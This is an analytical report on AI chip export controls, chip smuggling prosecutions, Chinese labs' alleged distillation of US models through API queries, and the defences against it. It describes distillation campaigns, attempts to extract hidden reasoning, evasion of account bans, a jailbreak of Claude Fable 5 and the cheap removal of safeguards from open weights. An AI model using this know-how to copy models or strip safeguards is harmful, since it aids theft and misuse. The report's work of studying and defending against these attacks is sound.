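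According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips that a data centre will use to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to the combined total of data centres that work as one. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. It also removed an earlier control on model weights.

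Twelve million TPP equals about 760 H100s. At 30% of full speed, they would perform 7 × 10^24 operations in a year, about a third of what Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. Or they could run about 7,600 of the agents in the earlier example. The rule therefore limits frontier training and very large deployments, but a company below the threshold can still run many copies of a trillion-parameter model.

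### Smuggled chips

Recent court cases involve far more hardware than anyone needs to run one copy of a model. In the largest, US prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. One of them, a former contractor for the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded guilty (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The company's co-founder denies the charges, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

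In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw dummy units because the real servers had already gone to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five US prosecutions, including this one, with 14 defendants in total.

In another case, prosecutors charged the owner of a California company with smuggling over $300 million worth of servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

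Prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 B300 servers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". They allege that 74 of the servers reached China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips per server, that is 592 chips, and each server could hold a trillion-parameter model without compression.

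The US government has also accused Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, of obtaining Nvidia chips that it bars from sale to Chinese companies. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had obtained servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. GB300 systems combine B300-generation chips with Nvidia's own processors. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes Kratsios's statement, in which he gave no quantity. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

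Documents that Bloomberg obtained in November describe a $65 million deal for Moonshot to rent 32 B300 servers in the Chinese city of Qingyang, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

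The 32 servers would contain 256 chips, eight in each. If each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, they would take about a year to train a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them used per token, on 20 trillion tokens. One of these servers could run the finished model.

These cases show only what investigators found. Stan cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China.

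### Do chip controls still matter?

Some of this evidence suggests that small models make chip controls pointless. Anyone with a gaming card can run a 30-billion-parameter model, and a few desktop computers can run one with a trillion parameters. To prevent this, or the campaigns Puri simulated, controls would have to cover ordinary computers.

Proposals to register groups of chips face the same difficulty. The strictest one in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Fifty A100s stay within that limit and have 4 TB of memory, enough for two uncompressed copies of a trillion-parameter model. Rahman therefore recommends limiting memory as well as computing power, to make hidden training harder. But a memory limit that covered any hardware able to hold a 4-bit copy of that model would be about 500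 GB, and almost every modern eight-chip AI server has more memory than that.

Kimi K3 approached the leading US systems even though Moonshot had comparatively little computing power, as Yu (2026) notes in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. This seems to be further evidence against the controls, unless Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips, as the US alleges. If it did, K3 doesn't show that a company could have done as well without them.

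The case for chip controls rests on training and large-scale use. Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists argued in a November 2026 letter to the US attorney general that smuggled chips give China the hardware both to develop advanced AI and to deploy it for military purposes. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) quotes the letter.

In Rahman's simulations, a developer with 34 small clusters of 16 chips each, connected by ordinary internet lines, could perform 10^25 operations within two years on about $31 million of hardware. Reaching 10^26 would take 4,706 clusters, with about 75,000 H100s costing $3.8 billion. The resulting model would be only as good as one trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations in a single data centre, partly because the memory in each cluster limits the model's size. These are estimates, and better methods could reduce this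 penalty. But compressing a finished model doesn't give its holder the chips to train the next one.

Moonshot's reported behaviour also suggests that the controls have some effect. In the week the United States announced the remote-access rule, the company dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If the Qingyang documents are accurate, it had also agreed to pay about 350% more than the US rate for its servers there.

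At that price, a fixed budget buys less than a quarter as much computing power. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the higher price sets a developer back by about ten months. The price matters far less to someone who already has the weights and wants to run one copy, since that takes a single server, or a few desktop computers that need no licence.

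## Copying abilities by querying a model

Someone who distils a closed model through its API collects only its answers, which the developer already sells to customers. The weights never leave the developer's servers, so encryption, guarded rooms and limits on copying the weight file do nothing to prevent distillation.

### The size of the data

A token of English text averages about four characters, so a billion tokens take up about 4 GB. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 TB even in their 4-bit release, about 390 times as much. Rinberg's rough figure for OpenAI is 1 TB of text sent out a day, or 4 GB about every six minutes.

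An egress limit high enough to serve customers therefore also allows distillation. Even under a very strict cap of 5.5 GB a day, an attacker would need a year to steal the uncompressed weights of a trillion-parameter model but could collect a billion tokens of answers in a day.

Buying the answers also costs far less than training a frontier model. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $25,000, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

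### What the copier still has to supply

To turn a model's answers into a new model, the copier needs a base model that already has broad knowledge, either its own or one that another developer has published. It also needs chips to train that model, and people who know which questions to ask and which answers to keep, since a teacher's failed attempts can make a student worse, as He and colleagues found.

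The distillation step needs few chips by the standards of frontier training. K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to *K2-Horizon*. Training a model of that design on 10 billion tokens of answers takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 5,800 hours on one H100 running at 30% of full speed. If K3's developer first trained it on 20 trillion tokens of ordinary text, that training took 2,000 times as much computation.

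Some methods of copying a closed model require more of the copier's own computing power. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that had Claude grade answers and prompts that had it generate tasks for reinforcement learning. The student model then has to attempt those tasks many times on the copier's chips. Anthropic concludes that export controls limit distillation as well as direct training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a shortage of computing power as the reason Chinese developers look for ways around the controls.

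### The reported campaigns

Anthropic published the first detailed report of copying a model's abilities by querying it in February 2026. Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. All three had targeted its abilities in reasoning, coding or the use of software tools.

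To attribute the campaigns, Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

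OpenAI and Google made similar reports that month. OpenAI told a House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, views OpenAI's disclosure as corroborating the pattern Anthropic found.

The reported numbers then grew. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses. By September, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, which targeted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

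The last column of the table assumes 2,000 tokens per answer. Real exchanges vary a lot in length, and long coding sessions can produce far more.

| Anthropic's report | Company accused | Exchanges | Estimated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 GB |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 27 GB |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | 13 million | 104 GB |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28 million | 224 GB |
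| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | 1.2 TB |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap. At the assumed length, the larger one is about as much data as the weights of a big model. An egress limit would still let this data through, because it is spread over months of ordinary-looking answers.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

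In November the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms were helping to supply training data. The chairs received classified briefings and consulted the US developers, but they also drew on the September advisory, so their report is only partly independent evidence.

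Distillation is ordinary practice. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. The US companies object to the use of their models' answers to build a competitor, which their terms of service forbid. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, described this to a Senate committee in April as a contractual violation. Members of Congress have since proposed heavier penalties.

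### Errors and gaps in the advisory

The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" includes Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in May, August and September 2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, so it can't have used those three models to train either one.

DeepSeek released updated versions under both names during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those. But the advisory dates the campaign from late 2024 to mid-2025, before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed. The list is therefore poor evidence about how DeepSeek made the models that surprised the industry in January 2025.

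The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download and run, so training on its output requires no access to OpenAI's servers. The agencies do not distinguish such cases from the use of closed models, and the list gives no token counts.

Anthropic and OpenAI had described some of the campaigns months earlier, so none of this is a reason to doubt that they happened. But the advisory's details need checking before anyone uses them to explain a particular model's abilities.

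### How much distillation contributes

NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. In February, Anthropic made the weaker claim that the Chinese laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has quantified how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

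The amount of text taken from a teacher model is a poor guide to how much it improves the student. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would contain about 7 billion tokens at the length assumed above, or 0.03% of a 20-trillion-token training set. But even a small amount of a good teacher's text can improve a model greatly, as 920 examples from R1 did for a base model's mathematics. Most of that gain probably came from knowledge the base model already had, so it is hard to say whether to attribute it to the teacher or the base model.

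DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that it had not trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained some answers from OpenAI's models.

Measuring how much the closed model's answers contributed would require training the same base model twice, with and without those answers, and giving both versions the same further training. The accused companies have published no such comparison, and outsiders don't have the companies' data.

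*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and the second solved 71.8%. The difference is about 43 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which is too large to attribute to chance. CAISI measured Opus 4.8 itself at 87.1%, though perhaps with different software around the model.

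The published figures leave out the student's score before distillation, which weakens the support the agencies can draw from its finishing within about 7 points of its teacher. If the student started at 70%, full reasoning added 10 points and summaries added almost nothing. If it started at 30%, most of its ability on this test came from Claude, whether it trained on full reasoning or summaries. The student in the study by He and colleagues already scored 57.9% on the same benchmark before distillation, which added up to 4 points.

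Which teacher model is copied may also matter less than the accusations imply. In Yang and colleagues' tests on terminal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 was the least effective of four teachers, perhaps partly because its records contained less of its reasoning. A copier who obtained more of that reasoning might do better.

Training on copied answers can greatly improve a model's coding and reasoning, especially when a company has a good base model and little time. It does not replace the base model, and nobody has shown that it accounts for most of what any of the six companies has achieved.

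### Kimi K3

Moonshot's K3, released in July 2026, is the most disputed case. It came within 3 points of Claude Fable 5 on the DeepSWE software benchmark. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model of Fable's strength until early 2027.

A week later, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). The September advisory repeats the charge, alleging that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

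After a White House official accused Kimi of copying from Anthropic, Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that the company deserved a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Xia said Moonshot must have done the research, distillation, training and release in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that independent researchers were also sceptical of the accusation, pointing to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

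Xia's argument is weaker than it sounds. Backlist (2026), a site that ranks social media posts, lists a comparison with Fable 5 dated 13 June, a month before K3 appeared. Fortune also reports that the US government temporarily put Fable under export controls, so 1 July may be when access resumed. The distillation step can also be quick. A cluster of 256 B300 chips could train a model of K3's design on 10 billion tokens in about nine hours, if each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and runs at 30% of full speed. Collecting the answers, checking them and testing the result would take longer, but a company could have trained an almost finished model on Fable's answers.

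The dates rule out a larger role for Fable, because Moonshot must have designed K3 and trained it on trillions of tokens of text well before June. Moonshot also trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, and no collection of answers could supply the engineering for that. Older Claude models could have played a larger role, since Anthropic reported in February that Moonshot was trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

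Benchmark scores do not establish whether Moonshot copied abilities from closed models. *JFinBench* (2026) tested a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Japanese financial exams. It scored 83.4, against 95.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 93.6 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Moonshot reports 65.7% for the same model and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. One would expect strong coding and weak specialist knowledge if Moonshot had copied coding skills from closed models, but also if it had put most of its own effort into coding, as many developers do.

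K3 did better on another task outside the usual coding tests. *K2-Horizon* describes a benchmark in which models look for known errors in research papers. K3 found 48.8% of them, close to Claude Fable 5.1's 51.9% but far below GPT-6 Astra's 77.4%. The comparison with Fable 5.1 favors K3, which ran at its maximum reasoning setting while Fable 5.1 ran at medium. Still, K3 seems to be more than a narrow copy of Claude's coding ability.

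The US government has also accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned Nvidia chips. Both accusations could be true, but if thousands of smuggled or rented chips account for more of K3's performance, distillation needs to account for less.

### Watching accounts and traffic

A single distillation request can look like any other. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which many honest customers might send. It becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one ability. Anthropic has built classifiers to recognise such patterns. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that start at maximum use and for subscriptions with far more traffic than usual.

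According to 许, Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts by October, some less than two hours after they began. Bans have a limited effect because the operators replace the accounts. Just Security notes that this happened within hours in the February campaigns.

This defence subjects honest customers to extra checks. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because the operators had most often exploited those routes. These are also customers with little money or with legitimate reasons to ask unusual questions. A company that runs automated tests on a model can produce heavy, repetitive traffic too.

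### Hiding the reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought is especially useful for training a student model, so the large US developers withhold it and show customers a summary. Anthropic's experiment suggests that this makes a difference of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's newer measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%, though it calls the evidence early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. It does not cover ordinary answers, which copiers can still train on. If a copier once needed a month to collect a given amount of reasoning, a 90% cut would stretch that to ten months and a 99% cut to over eight years, by which time the teacher model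 would be out of date.

OpenAI reports a similar improvement in laboratory tests. Attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). These rates cover only the attacks OpenAI tried, whereas Anthropic's figure is an estimate of what real copiers obtained.

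*The Distillation Game* (2026) found that students trained on reasoning summaries from commercial frontier models still recovered a nontrivial part of the models' ability. It is less certain whether hiding the full reasoning holds copiers back for long. OpenAI found that students trained on the exact reasoning stayed ahead of those trained on summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning. But in tests on small models, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that such gaps almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. If that holds for large models, hiding the reasoning mainly forces copiers to use more computing power, so it works best against those who are short of chips.

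The measures affect everyone who builds on these models. Anthropic no longer lets API accounts created after 31 August 2026 edit a conversation's history when using its newest models, and some developers had to rewrite their software. OpenAI's API drops the protected reasoning that follows any message a customer edits. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the first sign that an autonomous agent has gone wrong often appears in the reasoning.

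Anthropic also runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. If one request in 10,000 is a real attempt and the classifier catches them all, then at a 0.1% error rate it would block about ten honest requests for each real attempt. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards this accurate, including some honest requests blocked by mistake.

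### Altering the answers

A developer can also make its model's answers less useful for training other models. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. Researchers have looked for alterations that harm models trained on the answers but leave the answers useful to people.

Antidistillation sampling works while the model writes. It adds a second term to z, the score behind each token's probability:

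new score = z + λ × d

Here d uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate how much training on that token would harm the copier's model, and λ sets the strength of the effect. In the earlier example, the teacher continued "The cat sat on the" with "mat" 60% of the time, "sofa" 36% and "moon" 4%. If the second term adds 0.5 to the score of "sofa" and nothing to the others, the probabilities become 49%, 48% and 3%. Each sentence still makes sense, but a student trained on many of them learns the wrong proportions. Over a long chain of reasoning, many such changes should add up to worse training data.

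The changes can be visible in practice. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that this method made a model switch languages midway through an English mathematics problem and produce broken fragments of text. It also made every answer more expensive to generate. Even when the model reached the right answer, its reasoning could be hard to follow, which defeats the purpose of showing it to customers. The paper proposes a different method that produces cleaner text.

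Another approach is to rewrite the reasoning after the model has finished. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, and argues that earlier methods harmed the teacher too much to be practical. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) concentrates on the few sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning, so that the changes are harder to notice. Students trained on that altered text also did worse.

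These results depend on what the researchers allow the copier to do. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling under different assumptions about the copier's access and found that those assumptions could change whether the defense was judged to work. A student model that fails right after distillation may also recover with further training, so a drop of 61.3% may not be permanent.

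When a developer alters its model's answers to accounts it suspects of copying the model, a wrongly suspected customer may pay for worse answers without ever finding out, whereas a customer whose account is blocked knows about it and can appeal. An outside researcher testing the model's safety could also end up measuring the alterations instead of the model.

### Sharing threat data

Each developer sees only its own traffic, but the campaigns ran across several companies' models and cloud services. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It confirmed some of its attributions through partners who had seen the same operators. The agencies want developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity in the same way, and the House chairs also recommend sharing more threat information.

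Under the arrangement, companies are asked to pass information about customers to their competitors and the government. An honest customer who is reported by mistake could lose access to several services at once, with no obvious place to appeal.

Defence by one company also has limited value, because copiers can move to a competitor's less protected model, and the competitor earns money from them. 许 reports that Anthropic has given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers, and that the company says the industry's incentives favour doing nothing.

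All these defences stop working once a capable student's weights are public, because anyone can then download the student and train on its full reasoning and exact probabilities. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. The House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. The committee also says that removing the safeguards from the public weights costs only a few thousand dollars in computing.

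## Export controls on models

The US government has twice tried to control the export of AI models themselves, first with a rule on model weights in January 2025 and then with letters about two Anthropic models in June 2026. Neither is still in force. Compressing a model could have done little to take it outside either control, because neither used file size to decide which models to cover. Distilled students and published weights were much larger gaps.

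### Exports without a shipment

US export law covers software and technical information as well as physical goods, so emailing a controlled file to another country is an export, like shipping a chip there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, organized by category code. Before sending an item abroad, a company finds the item's category and checks whether it needs a licence for that destination and recipient. If it does, and no exception applies, the company must apply to BIS, which may approve the export, refuse it or attach conditions.

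An export can also take place inside the United States. When a company there releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to the person's home country. Lawyers call it a deemed export. The rule covers someone on a work visa, for example, but not a permanent resident. Working directly with a model's weights probably counts as a release of this kind, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

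| What happens | How BIS has traditionally treated it |
|---|---|
| A developer in California sends controlled weights to an office in Brazil | Export |
| The Brazilian office sends them on to India | Re-export |
| A Brazilian engineer in California works directly with the weights | Probably a deemed export to Brazil |
| A customer in Brazil queries the model through an API | Not an export |
| The developer posts the weights for anyone to download | Outside the regulations |

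The last row follows from a general exception for published information and software. Harvard Law Review links this exception to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds the practical reason that nobody can contain a file once people all over the world have downloaded it.

### The January 2025 rule

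The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first export control on model weights a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added category 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters would need a licence to send these weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for 18 close partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refusal for everyone else.

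Companies that had headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 countries and met certain security requirements could use an exception instead of applying for a licence. The exception let them keep the weights in most countries, but not in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. It put no new restrictions on access through an API.

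BIS chose training compute as its measure because it considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, and it promised to consider better measures if they appeared. It saw no point in controlling models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, since companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

The published-information exception kept open-weight models out of 4E091. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for now. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model, because there would be little reason to steal a model weaker than one available for free. The threshold would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved.

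To apply that exemption, BIS planned to compare models using an average of common benchmarks, which can hide large differences in dangerous abilities. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview on science questions but was far behind it at building attacks. An average made up mostly of tests like the science questions could have released a closed model from control while it was still far more dangerous than any open model.

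People could also do a lot of extra training on an open-weight model without bringing it under 4E091. The adapted version came under 4E091 only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself gives 2.5 × 10^25.) The distillation step estimated earlier for a model of Kimi K3's design would take about 6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/4,000 of 2.5 × 10^25.

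No exporter had to comply with 4E091. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the announcement was legally a policy of non-enforcement, and 4E091 remained in the regulations. BIS removed the control on weights in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

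### A quantized copy, a distilled student and an open rival

The text of 4E091 is still the most detailed attempt to write compression and distillation into export law, and the examples below test it. The first is the earlier model with one trillion parameters, whose training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, assumed here to be closed.

Quantizing a model did not change whether it was controlled, because the rule counted the operations used in training. BIS added a note that models trained abroad remained under control after fine-tuning or quantization. A copy at 1.15 bits per parameter would have needed the same licence as the original, even though its file was 14 times smaller.

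BIS counted a closed teacher's compute toward a student model's total if more than 10% of the student's training operations involved unpublished data from that teacher. The exporter had to include both the operations used to generate the data and those used to train the teacher. If a student learned from several closed teachers, only the one with the most training compute counted.

The table applies this to two students with 30 billion parameters each. The first trains from scratch on one trillion tokens of the teacher's text. The second trains on 20 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's answers.

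| Model | Its own training | Share using the teacher's text | Total under the rule | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 1.2 × 10^26 | – | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| First student | 1.8 × 10^23 | 100% | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Second student | 3.6 × 10^24 | 0.05% | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Open-weight model of equal ability | 1.2 × 10^26 | – | Exempt | No |

The second student is much more realistic, because copiers usually start from an existing base model. To pass 10%, its developer would have to collect about 2.2 trillion tokens from the teacher. At 2,000 tokens per answer, that is 1.1 billion exchanges, about seven times the number Anthropic attributed to the largest campaign it reported. The rule would therefore not have covered the kind of distillation that companies now complain about most.

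It is also hard to imagine how BIS would have enforced the rule against a student model trained in China. The developer would have had to report its use of a foreign competitor's model and then ask the US government for permission to share the student's weights.

In the last row, no licence is required, whatever the model can do, because the developer has published the weights. Some rival models would have needed no licence even if their developers had kept them closed. For example, if Moonshot trained K3 on 20 trillion tokens, the training took about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold.

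### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted organisations and Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was essentially the same model with safeguards, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and Anthropic had given officials a preview.

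Then an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak (a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration. The concern was that attackers could use the model to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits for them. According to Reddie, Anthropic responded that the jailbreak also worked on models that had been on sale for months.

On 12 June the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, without issuing a new rule for the whole industry. This one required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model.

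According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In a second letter, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

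On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The episode lasted 18 days. During that time, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to identify foreign users if it had to.

The letters named the two models and set no limit on file size, parameters or training compute. They would presumably still have covered a quantized copy of Fable 5. A student model trained on Fable 5's answers would have had a different name and developer, so Commerce would have needed a new letter and a way to enforce it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, so that developers know in advance which models would be controlled.

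### Is remote access an export?

Customers of Fable 5 received only its answers, not its weights. The Commerce Department still treated this as an export, the first time it had done so for access to an AI model.

BIS's earlier positions suggest the opposite. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In 2016, BIS also stated that merely potential access to a technology does not count as its release. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

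The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Fable's reported ability to write exploits gives the second ground some factual support, as Mayer Brown acknowledges, but that ground is a strange basis for a ban that also covered civilians from countries such as Canada.

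Distillation may be Commerce's best argument, because if a foreign company can reproduce a model's abilities from its answers, giving the company access might amount to giving it the technology. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner as a deemed export.

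The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code. But the regulations control the release of the technology itself, and someone who distils a model gets some of its abilities but not its weights. Commerce therefore has the weaker case on the arguments made so far.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. That would avoid the argument about release, since the customer plainly receives the answer. But Commerce did not use this theory, and it restricted the whole model without identifying any controlled item that the answers would help to make.

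Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model's answers are informational materials, which US sanctions law protects. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, leaving the legal question open.

BIS avoided this question in its November rule on remote access to chips by licensing the chips themselves, which are physical goods that plainly fall under export law. When a model is served from the United States, there is no physical export to license, because only text has to leave the country.

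### Measures against distillation

Other US proposals target the people who copy models. None of them had become law by mid-November 2026, as far as published reports show.

| Measure | What it does | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Declares foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat | Issued in April 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Creates a public list of attackers and allows sanctions against them | Approved by a House committee in April |
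| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Makes it easier for companies to share information about attacks | Introduced in July |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Has a federal agency write voluntary guidance on defences | Announced in October |

Michael Kratsios signed the White House memorandum on 23 April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A memorandum can set priorities for federal agencies, but it can't create new penalties, so attention has centred on H.R. 8283.

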